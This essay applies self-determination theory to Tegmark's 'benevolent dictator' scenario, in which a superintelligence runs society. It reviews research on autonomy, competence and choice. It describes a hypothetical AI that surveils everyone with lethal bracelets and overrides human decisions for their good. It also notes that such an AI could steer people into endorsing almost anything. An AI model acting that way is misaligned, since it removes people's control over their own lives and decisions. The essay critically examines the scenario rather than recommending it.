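# Autonomy and competence when an AI provides everything

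## The proposal and the theory of psychological needs

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. One proposal is to let such a system run society for people's benefit. The AI would produce goods, cure diseases and make the hard decisions. It would choose what to provide by consulting a model of human flourishing, which is its representation of what makes a human life go well. If the AI were capable and well-meaning, people would have everything that another party can give them. Some psychologists' work on motivation gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. According to one widely used theory, people also need autonomy, the feeling that their actions are their own, and competence, the feeling that they are effective at what they do. These needs are difficult for an AI to supply.

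In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes the arrangement in detail under the name "benevolent dictator". He presents it as one of twelve possible futures, not as a forecast. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve, which also include human extinction and a return to pre-technological life. In the benevolent dictatorship, a single superintelligence aims to work out what utopia would be for creatures with our evolved preferences, and then build it. Its designers chose not to make it maximise reported happiness, because it might do that by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It uses a subtler definition of flourishing instead, and Tegmark compares the result to an enriched zoo.

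The AI divides the Earth into sectors, and people move between them more or less as they like. In the knowledge sector, a student can ask the AI to guide them close to a beautiful result instead of revealing it, so that they have the joy of finding it themselves. In the traditional sector, people grow their own food without risking famine if the crop fails. Other sectors are for art, gaming, religion or parties. Nobody is poor or ill. The AI also watches everyone through bracelets that can sedate or kill the wearer. It bans weapons and rival superintelligences, and controls the size of the population.

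Some residents would like more say over their society, but they keep quiet because opposing the AI would be suicidal. Others accept the rules but are still unhappy. They can climb rocks or rediscover science, yet everyone knows that there is "no true challenge, merely entertainment". The AI already has the scientific answers, and people can get anything they might invent to improve their lives just by asking for it. Tegmark likens these people to the hero of a Julian Barnes story, who spends eons in a heaven of golf, gluttony and celebrity sex before requesting annihilation.

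A few pages earlier, though, Tegmark writes that most people in this world find their lives highly fulfilling and meaningful. This is hard to reconcile with his later description of many people whose lives feel pleasant but meaningless, unless the fulfilment wears off with time. A thought experiment cannot show whether it would, so answering that question requires some account of what people need and why.

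The complaint about challenge is separate from the more familiar complaint about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* lists three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the actor does it without her consent, and he does it only because he believes it will benefit her. The person doesn't have to have refused, since she may not know what is going on. If the dictator stopped a climber from attempting a dangerous face purely for her own sake, and without her agreement, that would meet all three conditions. The ban on weapons is a less clear case, since it also protects other people.

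Simply giving people things may not be paternalism. The encyclopedia's example is a father who doubts one child's ability to manage money and leaves the bequest to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father interfered with. Much of what Tegmark's AI does is even harder to call paternalism, because it gives people things they asked for. The worry about challenge would therefore remain even if everyone had consented to everything.

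### Three needs

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory (SDT). It is now a large research field. *Future directions for self-determination theory* (Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan, 2025) reports that 16,656 documents in one academic database name the theory, up to the end of 2024.

The theory grew out of experiments in the 1970s on intrinsic motivation, which is doing something because it is interesting and not for a separate reward. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) summarizes the main results. When experimenters paid people for an activity they already found interesting and then stopped paying, people did less of it than before they were paid. Threats, deadlines and surveillance also reduced interest, while offering a choice increased it. Praise for good performance raised interest and criticism lowered it. Deci and Ryan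 acknowledge that the effect of payment remains controversial, though a meta-analysis of 128 studies that they co-wrote supported it. To explain these results, they proposed that people need to feel self-determined and capable. They later added a third need, for connection with others.

Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and of endorsing what one does. If a woman gives up meat because she has thought about how farm animals live, and her husband eats the same dinners to avoid an argument, she acts autonomously and he does not. Ryan, Deci and colleagues, in *Building a Science of Motivated Persons* (2021), use an older contrast between feeling like the origin of one's behaviour and feeling like a pawn. Deci and Ryan complain that people confuse autonomy in this sense with independence. A patient who willingly leaves a decision to a doctor she trusts may be acting autonomously while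 relying entirely on the doctor.

Competence is the experience of being effective and mastering what one attempts. A learner driver has it when she gets the car into a tight parking space after a week of hitting the kerb. Relatedness is the experience of warmth and of mattering to other people, as when a friend remembers your job interview and rings that evening to ask about it. For Deci and Ryan, it includes caring for others as well as receiving care.

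### Needs, desires and drives

People use the word "need" loosely, including for desires that vary from one person to the next. *Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) gives the examples of a child needing a toy, an adolescent needing a new smartphone and an adult needing a holiday. In SDT, a basic psychological need is an experience that people require for growth and well-being, whether or not they value it. People must benefit when the need is satisfied and be harmed when it is thwarted. Many strong desires fail this test. Material purchases, for instance, do not reliably make people better off, even when they badly wanted them.

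Vansteenkiste and colleagues also require that a need be inherited as part of human nature, that it apply to everyone, and that it not be a by-product of another need. Self-esteem fails the last requirement, because people worry about their worth mainly when the three accepted needs are poorly met. Beneficence, the sense of doing good for others, was a promising candidate and seems to raise well-being. But when researchers measured the opposite experience, having a bad effect on others, they found that it explained no ill-being beyond what the three accepted needs did.

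The distinction matters for an AI built to look after people because granting their wishes can conflict with meeting their needs. Deci and Ryan suggest that an unusually strong desire to control a situation usually comes from earlier experiences that thwarted someone's needs, and that it is a form of compensation, much like overeating. An AI that took the desire at face value would supply more control and might leave those needs unmet. A short list of universal needs looks like a much better basis for a model of flourishing than a list of what people say they want.

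Most studies of these three needs show only that people with more need satisfaction report more well-being, which is weaker than showing that the needs are essential. Olafsen and Marescaux (2025), in *The bare necessities*, tested this more directly on employees. They used necessary condition analysis, which looks for cases that should not exist if a need is essential, such as people with high well-being and very little autonomy. Autonomy was necessary, and so was not having one's competence thwarted. Relatedness was necessary for some outcomes but not consistently. Howard and colleagues mention another recent study of the same type, in which all three needs were necessary for employees to thrive. This is decent support for the two needs that matter most here, but it comes from workplaces, and nobody has run the analysis on people who have no work to do.

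A need in this sense also differs from a drive such as hunger. In the drive theories that dominated the psychology of motivation in the mid-twentieth century, above all Clark Hull's, a bodily shortage pushes an animal to act until the shortage is met, and the animal then returns to rest, its normal state. These theories had trouble explaining curiosity and play, which well-fed animals and children engage in for no obvious bodily reason. Deci and Ryan assume instead that people are active by nature and tend to explore, practise and take on challenges without any shortage to push them. If they are right, people would still look for something to do even if an AI removed every shortage.

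People also look harder for food the hungrier they are, whereas people whose psychological needs are thwarted often adapt in ways that make things worse, such as giving up or chasing a substitute. Deci and Ryan give the example of a woman who starts to rigidly control her eating after others have long made their regard for her conditional. An AI that acted only on complaints could therefore miss the problem.

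Deci and Ryan illustrate the relation between needs and ordinary motives with a man who sits down at a piano in the evening and plays. He gets lost in the beauty of the piece and enjoys himself greatly. He would get no such pleasure if someone were forcing him to play, or if he felt unable to master the piece. His enjoyment therefore depends on feeling autonomous and competent, even though he is playing for the music rather than for those feelings, and may never think about them.

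This makes the needs unusual targets for a provider. The pianist gets his satisfaction while pursuing something else, and only because he cares about the music. It is not obvious what an AI would give him if it tried to provide a feeling of competence directly.

### Satisfaction, frustration and unfulfilment

SDT researchers originally treated a need as more or less satisfied, on a single scale, but they now separate satisfaction from frustration. A need is satisfied when the person has the experience they need, and frustrated when something actively thwarts it, as when a boss bullies an employee or a teacher tells a pupil that she is hopeless. Vansteenkiste and colleagues point out that although every frustrated need is unsatisfied, a need can also go unsatisfied when nothing is thwarting it.

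That leaves a gap, and several groups have proposed a third state to fill it. Cheon and colleagues (2019), in *Expanding Autonomy Psychological Need States from Two (Satisfaction, Frustration) to Three (Dissatisfaction)*, argued that students enter it when their classroom is indifferent to their need for autonomy. Reeve, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Extending self-determination theory's dual-process model to a new tripartite model*, call it dormancy, and Huyghebaert-Zouaghi, Ntoumanis and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking students' psychological need states*, call it unfulfilment. The definitions differ a little, but all describe a need that is merely left unmet. Reeve and colleagues give the example of someone who wants company. A warm conversation satisfies her need, being forbidden to join in frustrates it, and having nobody to talk to leaves it unfulfilled.

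The three states seem to go with different behaviour. In surveys of American high school students, Reeve and colleagues found that the third state predicted disengagement and similar signs of shutting down better than low satisfaction and high frustration did by themselves. They link frustration to resentment and defiance. Huyghebaert-Zouaghi and colleagues surveyed 473 high school and 1,143 college students in France and found that unfulfilment was the strongest predictor of detachment from studies and of thoughts about dropping out. However, high school students with unfulfilled competence were less inclined to drop out. Unfulfilment also predicted exhaustion at least as well as frustration did, which the researchers had not expected.

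These are students' self-report questionnaires, so they cannot establish causation. The third state is still controversial within SDT, and an attempt to find it among athletes failed.

Even so, the distinction helps in thinking about a benevolent AI, which has no reason to bully or belittle anyone. The more likely danger is that people's need for competence goes unfulfilled because nothing is left that requires competence. Huyghebaert-Zouaghi and colleagues describe unfulfilled autonomy as uncertainty and a lack of purpose or meaning, and unfulfilled competence as a sense of not performing or improving as well as one could. Tegmark's bored residents sound much like this. Because they are fictional, the resemblance is a reason to take the possibility seriously but not evidence that it would happen. Oddly, an AI devoted to people's welfare could have the same effect on them as a teacher who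 pays no attention.

### What a provider can hand over

Relatedness is probably the easier need to protect. An AI can supply many goods without taking away anyone's friends, and residents of the benevolent dictatorship still have one another and more free time to spend together. One person can also give affection to another. The need is not entirely safe, because Vansteenkiste and colleagues distinguish a giving side of relatedness from a receiving side, and people who lack nothing offer their friends fewer chances to help.

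Autonomy and competence are harder because both concern what a person does. Early experiments on praise hint at the difficulty. Deci and Ryan report that praise increased people's interest in an activity only when they felt responsible for having done it well.

An AI can end a person's hunger by giving her a meal, no matter who cooked it. It is much less clear that an AI, however capable and kind, can give her the experience of having done something herself.

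## Why people would have evolved these needs

If an AI did everything useful, people might lose interest in doing things for themselves. That depends partly on where the interest comes from. Tastes people pick up from their society could fade when the society changes. Deci and Ryan believe that the three needs are innate, and that they evolved because they helped our ancestors learn, cooperate and manage their own lives. A need with that history could easily outlast the conditions that made it useful.

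### Exploring on a full stomach

The idea that people like having an effect on things is older than SDT. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth stressed the "pleasure of being a cause" and argued in 1918 that people are born equipped to be active and to explore.

Later experiments showed that animals will explore without an outside reward. The encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives* reports that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar area full of compartments, and will learn to turn a wheel that opens the way to a new space, though they find no food or mate there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rhesus monkeys that explored puzzle boxes although nobody rewarded them for it. Some researchers responded by adding exploratory play to the list of drives, alongside hunger, thirst and lust.

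In *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), the Harvard psychologist Robert White argued for a different kind of innate motive. In Deci and Ryan's summary, White held that humans and other mammals have a source of energy that operates between bodily emergencies and does not come from a shortage. He called it effectance motivation, a desire to affect one's surroundings as well as to get things from them. A baby who keeps dropping her spoon from the high chair when she is neither hungry nor frightened is learning what she can do with her hand, which she will depend on later.

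These needs are only partly like hunger. Sheldon and Gunz (2009), in *Psychological needs as basic motives, not just experiential requirements*, found across three studies that people who felt short of autonomy, competence or relatedness wanted more of whichever they lacked, much as hungry people want food. But people who had plenty of an experience did not want it any less, whereas eating a large meal reduces appetite. This fits White's view that the motive keeps working when nothing is missing.

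### What the needs did for our ancestors

Deci and Ryan argue that people evolved a need for competence because humans are born into such different environments and cultures that they could not inherit every skill they would need. A child who enjoys learning for its own sake would practise more than one who learns only for rewards, so she would pick up the skills her way of life requires and be better prepared for anything new. Deci and Ryan suggest that an interest in challenge and exploration helped our ancestors find alternative foods, work out where game animals migrated, and master the skills and rituals of those around them.

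They see a benefit to groups as well. If each person develops her own talents, the group ends up with a range of specialists, and everyone gains from having a good tracker and a good toolmaker. They also point out that other mammals with a long period of dependency and a lot of brain development after birth share this open-ended motive.

On this account, relatedness grew out of the care that animals already gave their offspring. Once humans lived by hunting and foraging in groups, they benefited from extending that attachment to people outside the family. Members of a close group shared food and protected one another. They were also more willing to take on the group's values and knowledge, which made both easier to pass on.

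The argument for autonomy is more abstract. Living things have to coordinate many demands at once, and Deci and Ryan treat human autonomy as an elaborate form of this self-regulation. Someone who acts autonomously weighs a situation against all of her needs, instead of letting one pressure or reward take over. As a cautionary example, Deci and Ryan cite an experiment James Olds reported in 1958, in which rats worked for electrical stimulation of the brain until they were exhausted and starving.

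This is the weakest of the three arguments. It gives good reason to think that an animal should be able to balance its needs, but it doesn't establish that people need to *feel* that their actions are their own. To connect the two, Deci and Ryan propose that the feeling works as a sensor, alerting people when something else is steering their behaviour. That is plausible, but the rats are not evidence for it. If self-regulation is as basic to living things as Deci and Ryan say, the rats had it too, and it did not protect them.

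### When the skill is no longer useful

Deci and Ryan distinguish the aim of competence motivation, which is the pleasure of being effective, from its evolutionary benefit, which was survival and reproduction. A person can have the motive without thinking about either benefit. A girl who spends an afternoon learning to skip stones may be preparing for adulthood, but she just wants to get the stone across the pond.

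For most of human history, people who got better at something were usually getting better at something useful, so a liking for mastery reliably led them to useful skills. But the liking doesn't have to depend on the skill being useful, so people can still enjoy mastering a skill that no longer benefits them. Similarly, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and people kept that taste when sugar became cheap enough to eat in unhealthy amounts.

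If an AI took over all useful work, it would remove the reason the need for competence evolved without removing the need. People would still enjoy mastering things and suffer if they never mastered anything. The same applies to autonomy. If an AI balanced all of a person's needs for her, she would no longer have to do it herself, but she might mind being steered as much as ever. Natural selection might eventually weaken both needs, but far too slowly to help anyone alive when the AI arrived.

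The laboratory animals offer some direct support, because their keepers feed them, much as an AI would provide for people. A caged monkey will open a puzzle box even though the skill won't help it survive, which shows that the motive can persist without its function. This doesn't show that an animal with no boxes to open would be worse off, which is the more important claim for people who are provided with everything.

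It also leaves open what the human need responds to. If people only have to feel effective, skipping stones might be enough, and the end of useful work would be a smaller loss than it seems. But if the motive evolved partly because specialists were valuable to their group, people may need to feel that others have a use for their skills. Bram Buunk and Aukje Nauta gave some support to this second possibility in a commentary that *Psychological Inquiry* printed with Deci and Ryan's article. They objected that needs located within the individual are not enough, because human motivation is primarily social. If an AI provided everything, people could still practise archery, but there might be no group that depended on them for it.

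### Does everyone have them?

If a need is innate, it should appear in people of every culture. In 2001 Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared autonomy, competence and relatedness with seven other candidate needs. They asked people to describe the most satisfying events in their lives and rate how strongly each of the ten needs featured in them. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four, both in how strongly they featured and in how closely they were associated with good feelings about the event. Self-esteem also did well. Popularity, luxury, physical health and self-actualisation mattered less. The basic pattern was the same in American and South Korean samples.

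This test is useful because other candidates could have scored higher than the three needs. However, it shows what good moments are like, which is not quite the same as what people need. Someone might remember winning a race as the best day of the year and still do perfectly well without races. The test also doesn't show that there are only three needs. When psychologists later ran a similar test that included feeling moral, it often scored as high as the three accepted needs, or higher, in people's peak experiences.

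*Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2014) offers a more demanding comparison. It responds to the view that needs are cultural products, so that people benefit mainly from whatever they have learned to value. On that view, autonomy would help Americans, whose culture prizes it, much more than it would help people in China. Deci, Ryan and Sheldon co-wrote the paper, so the theory's supporters were testing their own theory.

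Their first study surveyed 324 high school students in China and 359 first-year psychology students in Belgium. Students with more autonomy and competence had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression, and the researchers found no difference between the countries in the strength of these links. Relatedness added nothing to the prediction once they accounted for the other two needs. The autonomy measure was unreliable in China, where answers to its three questions correlated only weakly with one another.

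For the second study, the researchers wrote a better questionnaire and gave it to 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. They used half of the sample to develop the questionnaire and the other half to test the theory. For each need, students who felt it was more satisfied reported greater vitality (feeling alive and full of energy), and students who felt it was more frustrated reported more symptoms of depression. These links held after the researchers controlled for income, health and satisfaction with money, and again they did not differ detectably by country.

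Competence was linked to vitality about twice as strongly as autonomy or relatedness was. But it had no separate link with life satisfaction, which depended on the other two. If that pattern is real, people who never got to be good at anything might say they were satisfied with their lives while having little energy.

The researchers dropped questions that seemed to mean different things in different places, including "I feel free to do things my own way", which may suggest independence to Chinese readers more than willingness. Dropping it fits SDT's definition of autonomy, but it means that the study supports a universal need to act willingly and provides little evidence about whether people everywhere want to make their own decisions.

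### People who say they don't care

Suppose a man grows up with an AI that does everything for him, and he says he has no interest in being good at anything. By SDT's definition of a need, a benevolent AI would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't need competence, even though he places little value on it.

Chen and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first they asked students how important each need was to them, and in the second how much they wished for more of it. Neither answer detectably changed how much students seemed to benefit when the need was satisfied. Wishing for more also did not change the apparent harm when the need was frustrated. They conclude that even people who don't value or desire the needs gain from having them met.

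That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The research found no sign that caring about these needs matters, but it was poorly suited to finding people who don't care. In the first study, the average importance rating for each need was between 3.9 and 4.7 on a five-point scale in both countries, so the sample probably included few indifferent people. The wishes in the second study varied more, but students whose needs were already satisfied tended to wish for less. A student who had little desire for more competence may have been content with what she had rather than indifferent to it.

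Indirect measures of motives give slightly different results. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier studies that inferred people's motives from their responses to pictures instead of asking about them. In those studies, people with weaker motives for achievement or for being with others benefited less from having the related need satisfied, although they still benefited. One study found this difference in how absorbed people were in a sports course, but not in their general well-being. The need for competence may well be universal and still matter more to some people than to others.

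In the same comparison, students whose needs were better satisfied rated those needs as more important, but had less desire for more satisfaction. Chen and colleagues suggest that people learn to value a need by having it met, and that long frustration may lead them to devalue it. If they are right, we should expect the man who grew up with the AI to be indifferent to these needs, and we shouldn't treat his indifference as evidence that he lacks them.

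Ding and Kuvaas's *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (2025) looked for individuals who do fine without a need, using the same kind of analysis as Olafsen and Marescaux on 550 German employees and 417 British and American ones. The results generally supported the claim that all three needs are necessary. Low satisfaction of the needs especially limited enjoyment of work and vigour at work.

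### What evolution does and does not settle

Even if everyone has these needs, that would not prove that they evolved. Every society so far has had to teach its children to be capable, and adults everywhere praise a child who manages something difficult, so people all over the world could have learned to need competence. Whether the need is innate or learned would hardly matter today, but it could matter a great deal if an AI provides everything, since a need that people learn from a society where they have to work might disappear along with the work. The animal experiments favour an innate motive, at least for exploration, but they provide much less evidence about autonomy.

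Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that selection produces needs as general as autonomy and competence. David Buss argues that psychological mechanisms are likely to be specific to particular problems. Leda Cosmides, for example, found that people reason more accurately about "if-then" rules when the rule concerns a social exchange, which she took as evidence of a mechanism for detecting cheats. If the mind consists of many such mechanisms, people may have separate motives to get food, win status and so on, rather than a general need for competence. An AI that satisfied each of these motives might then leave people with no unmet need.

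Deci and Ryan accept that specialised mechanisms exist but argue that something has to coordinate them. They call a model of the mind without this coordination a "heap of stones". They cite later work suggesting that Cosmides's effect depends on how close people feel to the other party, so relatedness may help switch the mechanism on or off. But they leave open what counts as an adaptation, which is much of what the dispute is about.

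Adaptive stories are also easy to invent. Deci and Ryan write that curiosity "no doubt conveyed advantages" to our ancestors, which is reasonable but is not evidence. If people turned out to be idle by nature, one could explain that just as easily by arguing that selection should favour animals that rest when they are full, because exploring burns energy and attracts predators. A better test would use a prediction that could fail, for instance that species with longer childhoods explore more than their close relatives. Deci and Ryan's remark about mammals with long dependency suggests such a test, but they don't carry it out.

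Finally, an evolved trait can still be bad for the person who has it. Selection favours whatever leads to more surviving descendants, and jealousy or constant worry might do that. Deci and Ryan write that in harsh conditions people become defensive, withdraw concern from others or turn antisocial, and that these responses probably had adaptive value too. The need for competence and the habit of shutting other people out could therefore both have evolved. Deci and Ryan recommend only the first, and they need evidence about well-being to make that distinction.

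So the case for including competence in a model of flourishing has to rest on how people fare with and without it. Evolution gives us reason to expect that people will still need competence when the work is gone. But it gives us no reason to think that hunting, farming or programming is worth preserving for its own sake, or that it would be wrong to alter people so that they no longer had the need.

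## Autonomy when someone else decides what is good for you

Suppose an AI that looks after everyone notices that a fifty-year-old man hardly moves all day and starts sending him an exercise plan each morning. He didn't ask for the plan and would never have come up with it. The plan is good for him, and the AI understands why better than he does. SDT researchers would want to know why he does the exercises before concluding that he had lost any autonomy.

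### From pressure to endorsement

Deci and Ryan arrange people's reasons for acting on a scale that runs from outside pressure to full endorsement. People move towards endorsement through internalisation, which means making someone else's demand their own.

External regulation is at the bottom. The man exercises because the AI gives him concert tickets when he finishes the plan, or withholds something he likes when he doesn't. If the AI stopped checking, he would probably stop exercising. A little higher up, he exercises because he would be ashamed to skip a day, even though nobody would punish him. Deci and Ryan call this introjection and borrow a therapist's description of it as swallowing a rule whole without digesting it. The pressure now comes from inside him, but Deci and Ryan (1987) still class such behaviour as controlled, not truly chosen.

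The next level is identification. The man exercises because he accepts that it matters for his health, even if he finds squats tedious. In the fullest form, integration, exercise also fits with everything else he cares about, such as going hill walking with his daughter when he is seventy. He might also come to love swimming for its own sake, which Deci and Ryan count as intrinsic motivation. Or he might not exercise at all, because he sees no point in it or doubts that he could manage it.

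An AI that only counted his completed walks would have trouble telling whether he walked out of guilt or willingly. Deci and Ryan describe a study of children's reasons for doing schoolwork. Children who worked to avoid guilt or shame and children who accepted the value of the work both said that they tried hard, and their parents thought they were motivated. But working to avoid guilt or shame was associated with anxiety and coping badly with failure, while accepting the value of the work was associated with enjoying school.

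The scale concerns a person's reasons, so it doesn't matter much who had the idea. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) says that someone with only one option can still feel autonomous if she accepts its value or finds it interesting. *Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (Calvo, Peters and Ryan, 2018) applies the same idea to software and points out that people often give up control voluntarily. On this view, the man could let the AI plan every workout for the rest of his life without losing any autonomy.

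### Removing, choosing and pressing

An AI that provides for people can affect their autonomy in several ways, which are easy to confuse if they are all called "provision". It can remove options, for instance by closing a dangerous cliff path. It can choose for someone among options that remain open, such as swimming and cycling. It can also pressure him to go along with its choice. The AI can do one of these without the others. For example, it might choose swimming for him but still let him cycle and put no pressure on him to swim.

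SDT researchers expect pressure to do the most harm, because it makes people feel that someone else is the cause of what they do. They have studied rewards more than any other form of pressure. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), by Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner, measures the harm as the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Rewards for taking part lowered the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Rewards lowered people's self-reported interest by less, about 0.15. Other researchers who pooled much of the same literature concluded that the harm was limited and easy to prevent.

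Teachers can pressure students without offering rewards, and this pressure seems to be stressful. Ryan and Deci describe an experiment in which students met a controlling, a neutral or an autonomy-supportive teacher. Compared with students who met the neutral teacher, those who met the controlling teacher had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva afterwards, and those who met the supportive teacher had less.

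If the AI only chooses for the man, SDT researchers expect the effect to depend on whether he endorses the choice. The same applies if it removes an option, but how it does so may also matter. The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that when people see someone take an option away, they want it more and think less of what remains. A fence across the cliff path would probably make the path more attractive to the man. If the AI quietly kept him from ever hearing of the path, he would have nothing to resent, so a theory based on how people experience their actions offers little basis for objecting.

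### The same puzzles, chosen or assigned

It is hard to test whether choice itself is good for people, because people who choose usually end up with something they like better. In *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior*, Zuckerman, Porac and Lathin (1978) dealt with part of this problem by putting 80 participants in pairs. One member of each pair picked three puzzles out of six and decided how long to spend on each. The other had to do the same puzzles for the same lengths of time. In a free period afterwards, the choosers spent more time on puzzles than their partners did, by about half a standard deviation.

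This design, which psychologists call yoking, matches the tasks but not how much the participants like them, because the chooser works on her own favourites and her partner works on a stranger's. An AI that knew the partner's tastes could assign him exactly what he would have picked. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit of choosing would then remain.

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) pooled 41 studies of this general kind, all from the United States and Canada. Choice raised intrinsic motivation by 0.30 or 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. Unpublished studies had found effects about half as large as published ones, so some weak results were probably missing. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to between 0.21 and 0.24. At that size, the average person given a choice is more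 motivated than about 59 per cent of people without one, compared with 50 per cent if choice had no effect. This benefit is real but much smaller than one might expect from satisfying a basic need. However, the experiments were brief, and most involved puzzles, games and classroom exercises.

Choice had a larger effect, 0.59, on how competent people felt, and the effect was in the same direction in all 11 comparisons. Choice did not reliably help people learn more.

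Some of the details suggest that an AI could offer choices without giving people their full benefit. Letting people choose had no effect on motivation when the experimenters also rewarded them for the task, although only five samples tested this. If the AI let the man pick his own exercises and then paid him to do them, the payment might cancel the benefit of choosing. Choice also had a smaller effect when experimenters steered people toward an option. In one study, the experimenter offered six activities, then said it would be helpful if the participant took the comedy tape. The average effect in studies designed this way was 0.20, compared with 0.37 in yoked studies.

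The choices that seemed to help most were trivial, such as naming a character in a maths game or picking the music for an aerobics class. Their effect was 0.59, compared with 0.16 for choosing between whole activities. Several SDT researchers had predicted the reverse, since a choice that reflects someone's values should do more for autonomy. The gap was not statistically reliable under the more cautious of the two models, so it may not be real. If it is, an AI could make every important decision and still provide much of the measured benefit by letting people choose details such as colours. Calvo and colleagues similarly warn that a technology can support a need at one level of a person's life while undermining it at another.

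The evidence on removing options is weaker. As Brehm's argument would suggest, choosers had a bigger advantage over people the experimenter had openly denied a choice than over people who had simply received a task. But that difference also disappeared under the more cautious model.

### When mothers choose

The best-known challenge to SDT on this subject is *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999), which studied Anglo American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. Some children chose which of six kinds of word puzzle to do, some did a puzzle they believed the experimenter had chosen for them, and some did one they believed their mother had chosen.

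The Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, and disliked their mother's choice about as much as the experimenter's. The Asian American children were most motivated when their mother had chosen. Patall and colleagues calculated that, in a free period, these children spent about one standard deviation less time on the puzzles if they had chosen for themselves than if their mother had, and about one standard deviation more than if the experimenter had. A second experiment, using a computer maths game, had the same pattern, with classmates in place of the mother and children at another school in place of the experimenter. The Asian American children did best when their classmates had chosen.

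Some of the differences among the Anglo American children exceeded two and a half standard deviations, which is enormous for this type of experiment. Each group had fewer than twenty children, and Patall and colleagues treated several of these results as outliers, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

Iyengar and Lepper concluded that personal choice matters less to people who see themselves mainly as members of a group. Deci and Ryan replied that choice and autonomy are different. A child who trusts her mother may take on her mother's choice as her own and then follow it willingly.

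Bao and Lam (2008), in *Who Makes the Choice?*, tested this reply in Hong Kong. If it is correct, a child's closeness to the person choosing should be what matters. They first surveyed 56 children taking optional after-school courses. Among children who were not close to their mothers, those who had picked their own course were keener on it. Who had picked the course made no detectable difference among children who were close to their mothers.

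To rule out the possibility that mothers who are close to their children simply know what they like, Bao and Lam gave 58 ten- and eleven-year-olds a word puzzle. One class chose their puzzles. The researchers gave the other class the same puzzles and told them that their mothers had chosen for them by phone, although nobody had called the mothers. Again, choosing made a large difference to children who were not close to their mothers and almost none to children who were. A third study, with teachers in place of mothers, had nearly the same result.

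In their final study, Bao and Lam asked 99 children why they did their schoolwork and placed them on the internalisation scale. Such scores usually add points for enjoying or valuing the work and subtract points for shame or outside pressure. Children with higher scores were more motivated, however close they were to their teacher. Bao and Lam conclude that children who are close to the adult choosing for them can do without choice because they still feel autonomous. That fits their results well, but it depends on how autonomous children felt when their mothers or teachers had supposedly chosen for them, which the studies never measured.

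Children who had chosen their own puzzle found about 16 words, while those who thought their mother had chosen it found between 13 and 14. Bao and Lam found no sign that children's closeness to their mother removed this gap. A child could apparently be happy with her mother's choice and still do slightly worse on the puzzle. However, the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so one class may have been better at word puzzles.

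An AI that decides for people would therefore do better if they felt about it as these children felt about their mothers, which is encouraging for willing dependence. *The Chinese Classroom Paradox* compares how children in China and the United States saw the same controlling behaviour by teachers. In both countries, children who were close to their teacher thought the behaviour less controlling. A close relationship may really make a command less of an imposition, but it may instead make people worse at noticing the imposition. An AI that was good at getting people to like it could benefit in both cases.

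### What autonomy support requires

SDT researchers call their method for getting people to do something without controlling them autonomy support. Ryan and Deci describe it mainly in teachers. A supportive teacher tries to see the work from the student's point of view, offers meaningful choices, and gives a reason when she requires something. Compared with a controlling teacher, she listens more and offers a hint rather than the answer when a student gets stuck.

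An AI can support people's autonomy and still guide them. Ryan and Deci distinguish control from structure, which includes clear goals, consistent rules and useful feedback, and they think students do best with plenty of both structure and autonomy support. The AI could tell the man exactly how far to walk and how his pace compares with last month's. It would become controlling if it told him he should be ashamed of his pace.

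Deci and three colleagues tested the main parts of the method in a 1994 experiment, which Deci and Ryan summarise. Participants did a boring task. The experimenters varied whether they explained why it was worth doing, whether they acknowledged that it was dull, and whether they emphasised choice over control. Each of the three practices made people more likely to carry on with the task later, when they didn't have to.

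When the experimenters had used at least two of the three techniques, the more people carried on with the task, the more they valued it and the freer they felt. When the experimenters had used one or none, the more people carried on, the less they enjoyed it and the less free they felt. Deci and Ryan take this as a sign that the second group had only introjected the demand.

So the AI should explain what the walks will do for the man's heart, admit that squats are dull, and let him change the plan. Letting him change it is the most demanding of the three. Deci and Ryan write that people can fully integrate a demand only if they are free to think it over and to modify it where necessary. If the AI listened patiently to the man's objections and then sent the same plan every morning, it would not meet that condition.

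Autonomy support also raises a concern, because it seems to persuade people whether or not the activity is worth doing. The participants in this experiment came to value an activity that the researchers had chosen because it was uninteresting. This is a minor worry in a classroom, because students also hear from other teachers, friends and parents. But if everyone relied on an AI for reasons to do things as well as for exercise plans, the AI could use autonomy support to get people to endorse almost anything.

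### Giving control and taking it back

Puzzles and exercise plans take up a small part of anyone's life. Nursing homes come closer to providing everything. In 1976, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had so few decisions to make.

In a field experiment at a home in Connecticut, the administrator gave different talks to the residents of two floors. She told one group that they were responsible for themselves, gave them some choices and offered each a plant to look after. She told the other group that the staff were responsible for them, and the staff watered the residents' plants. The first group became more alert and active than the second and reported feeling better.

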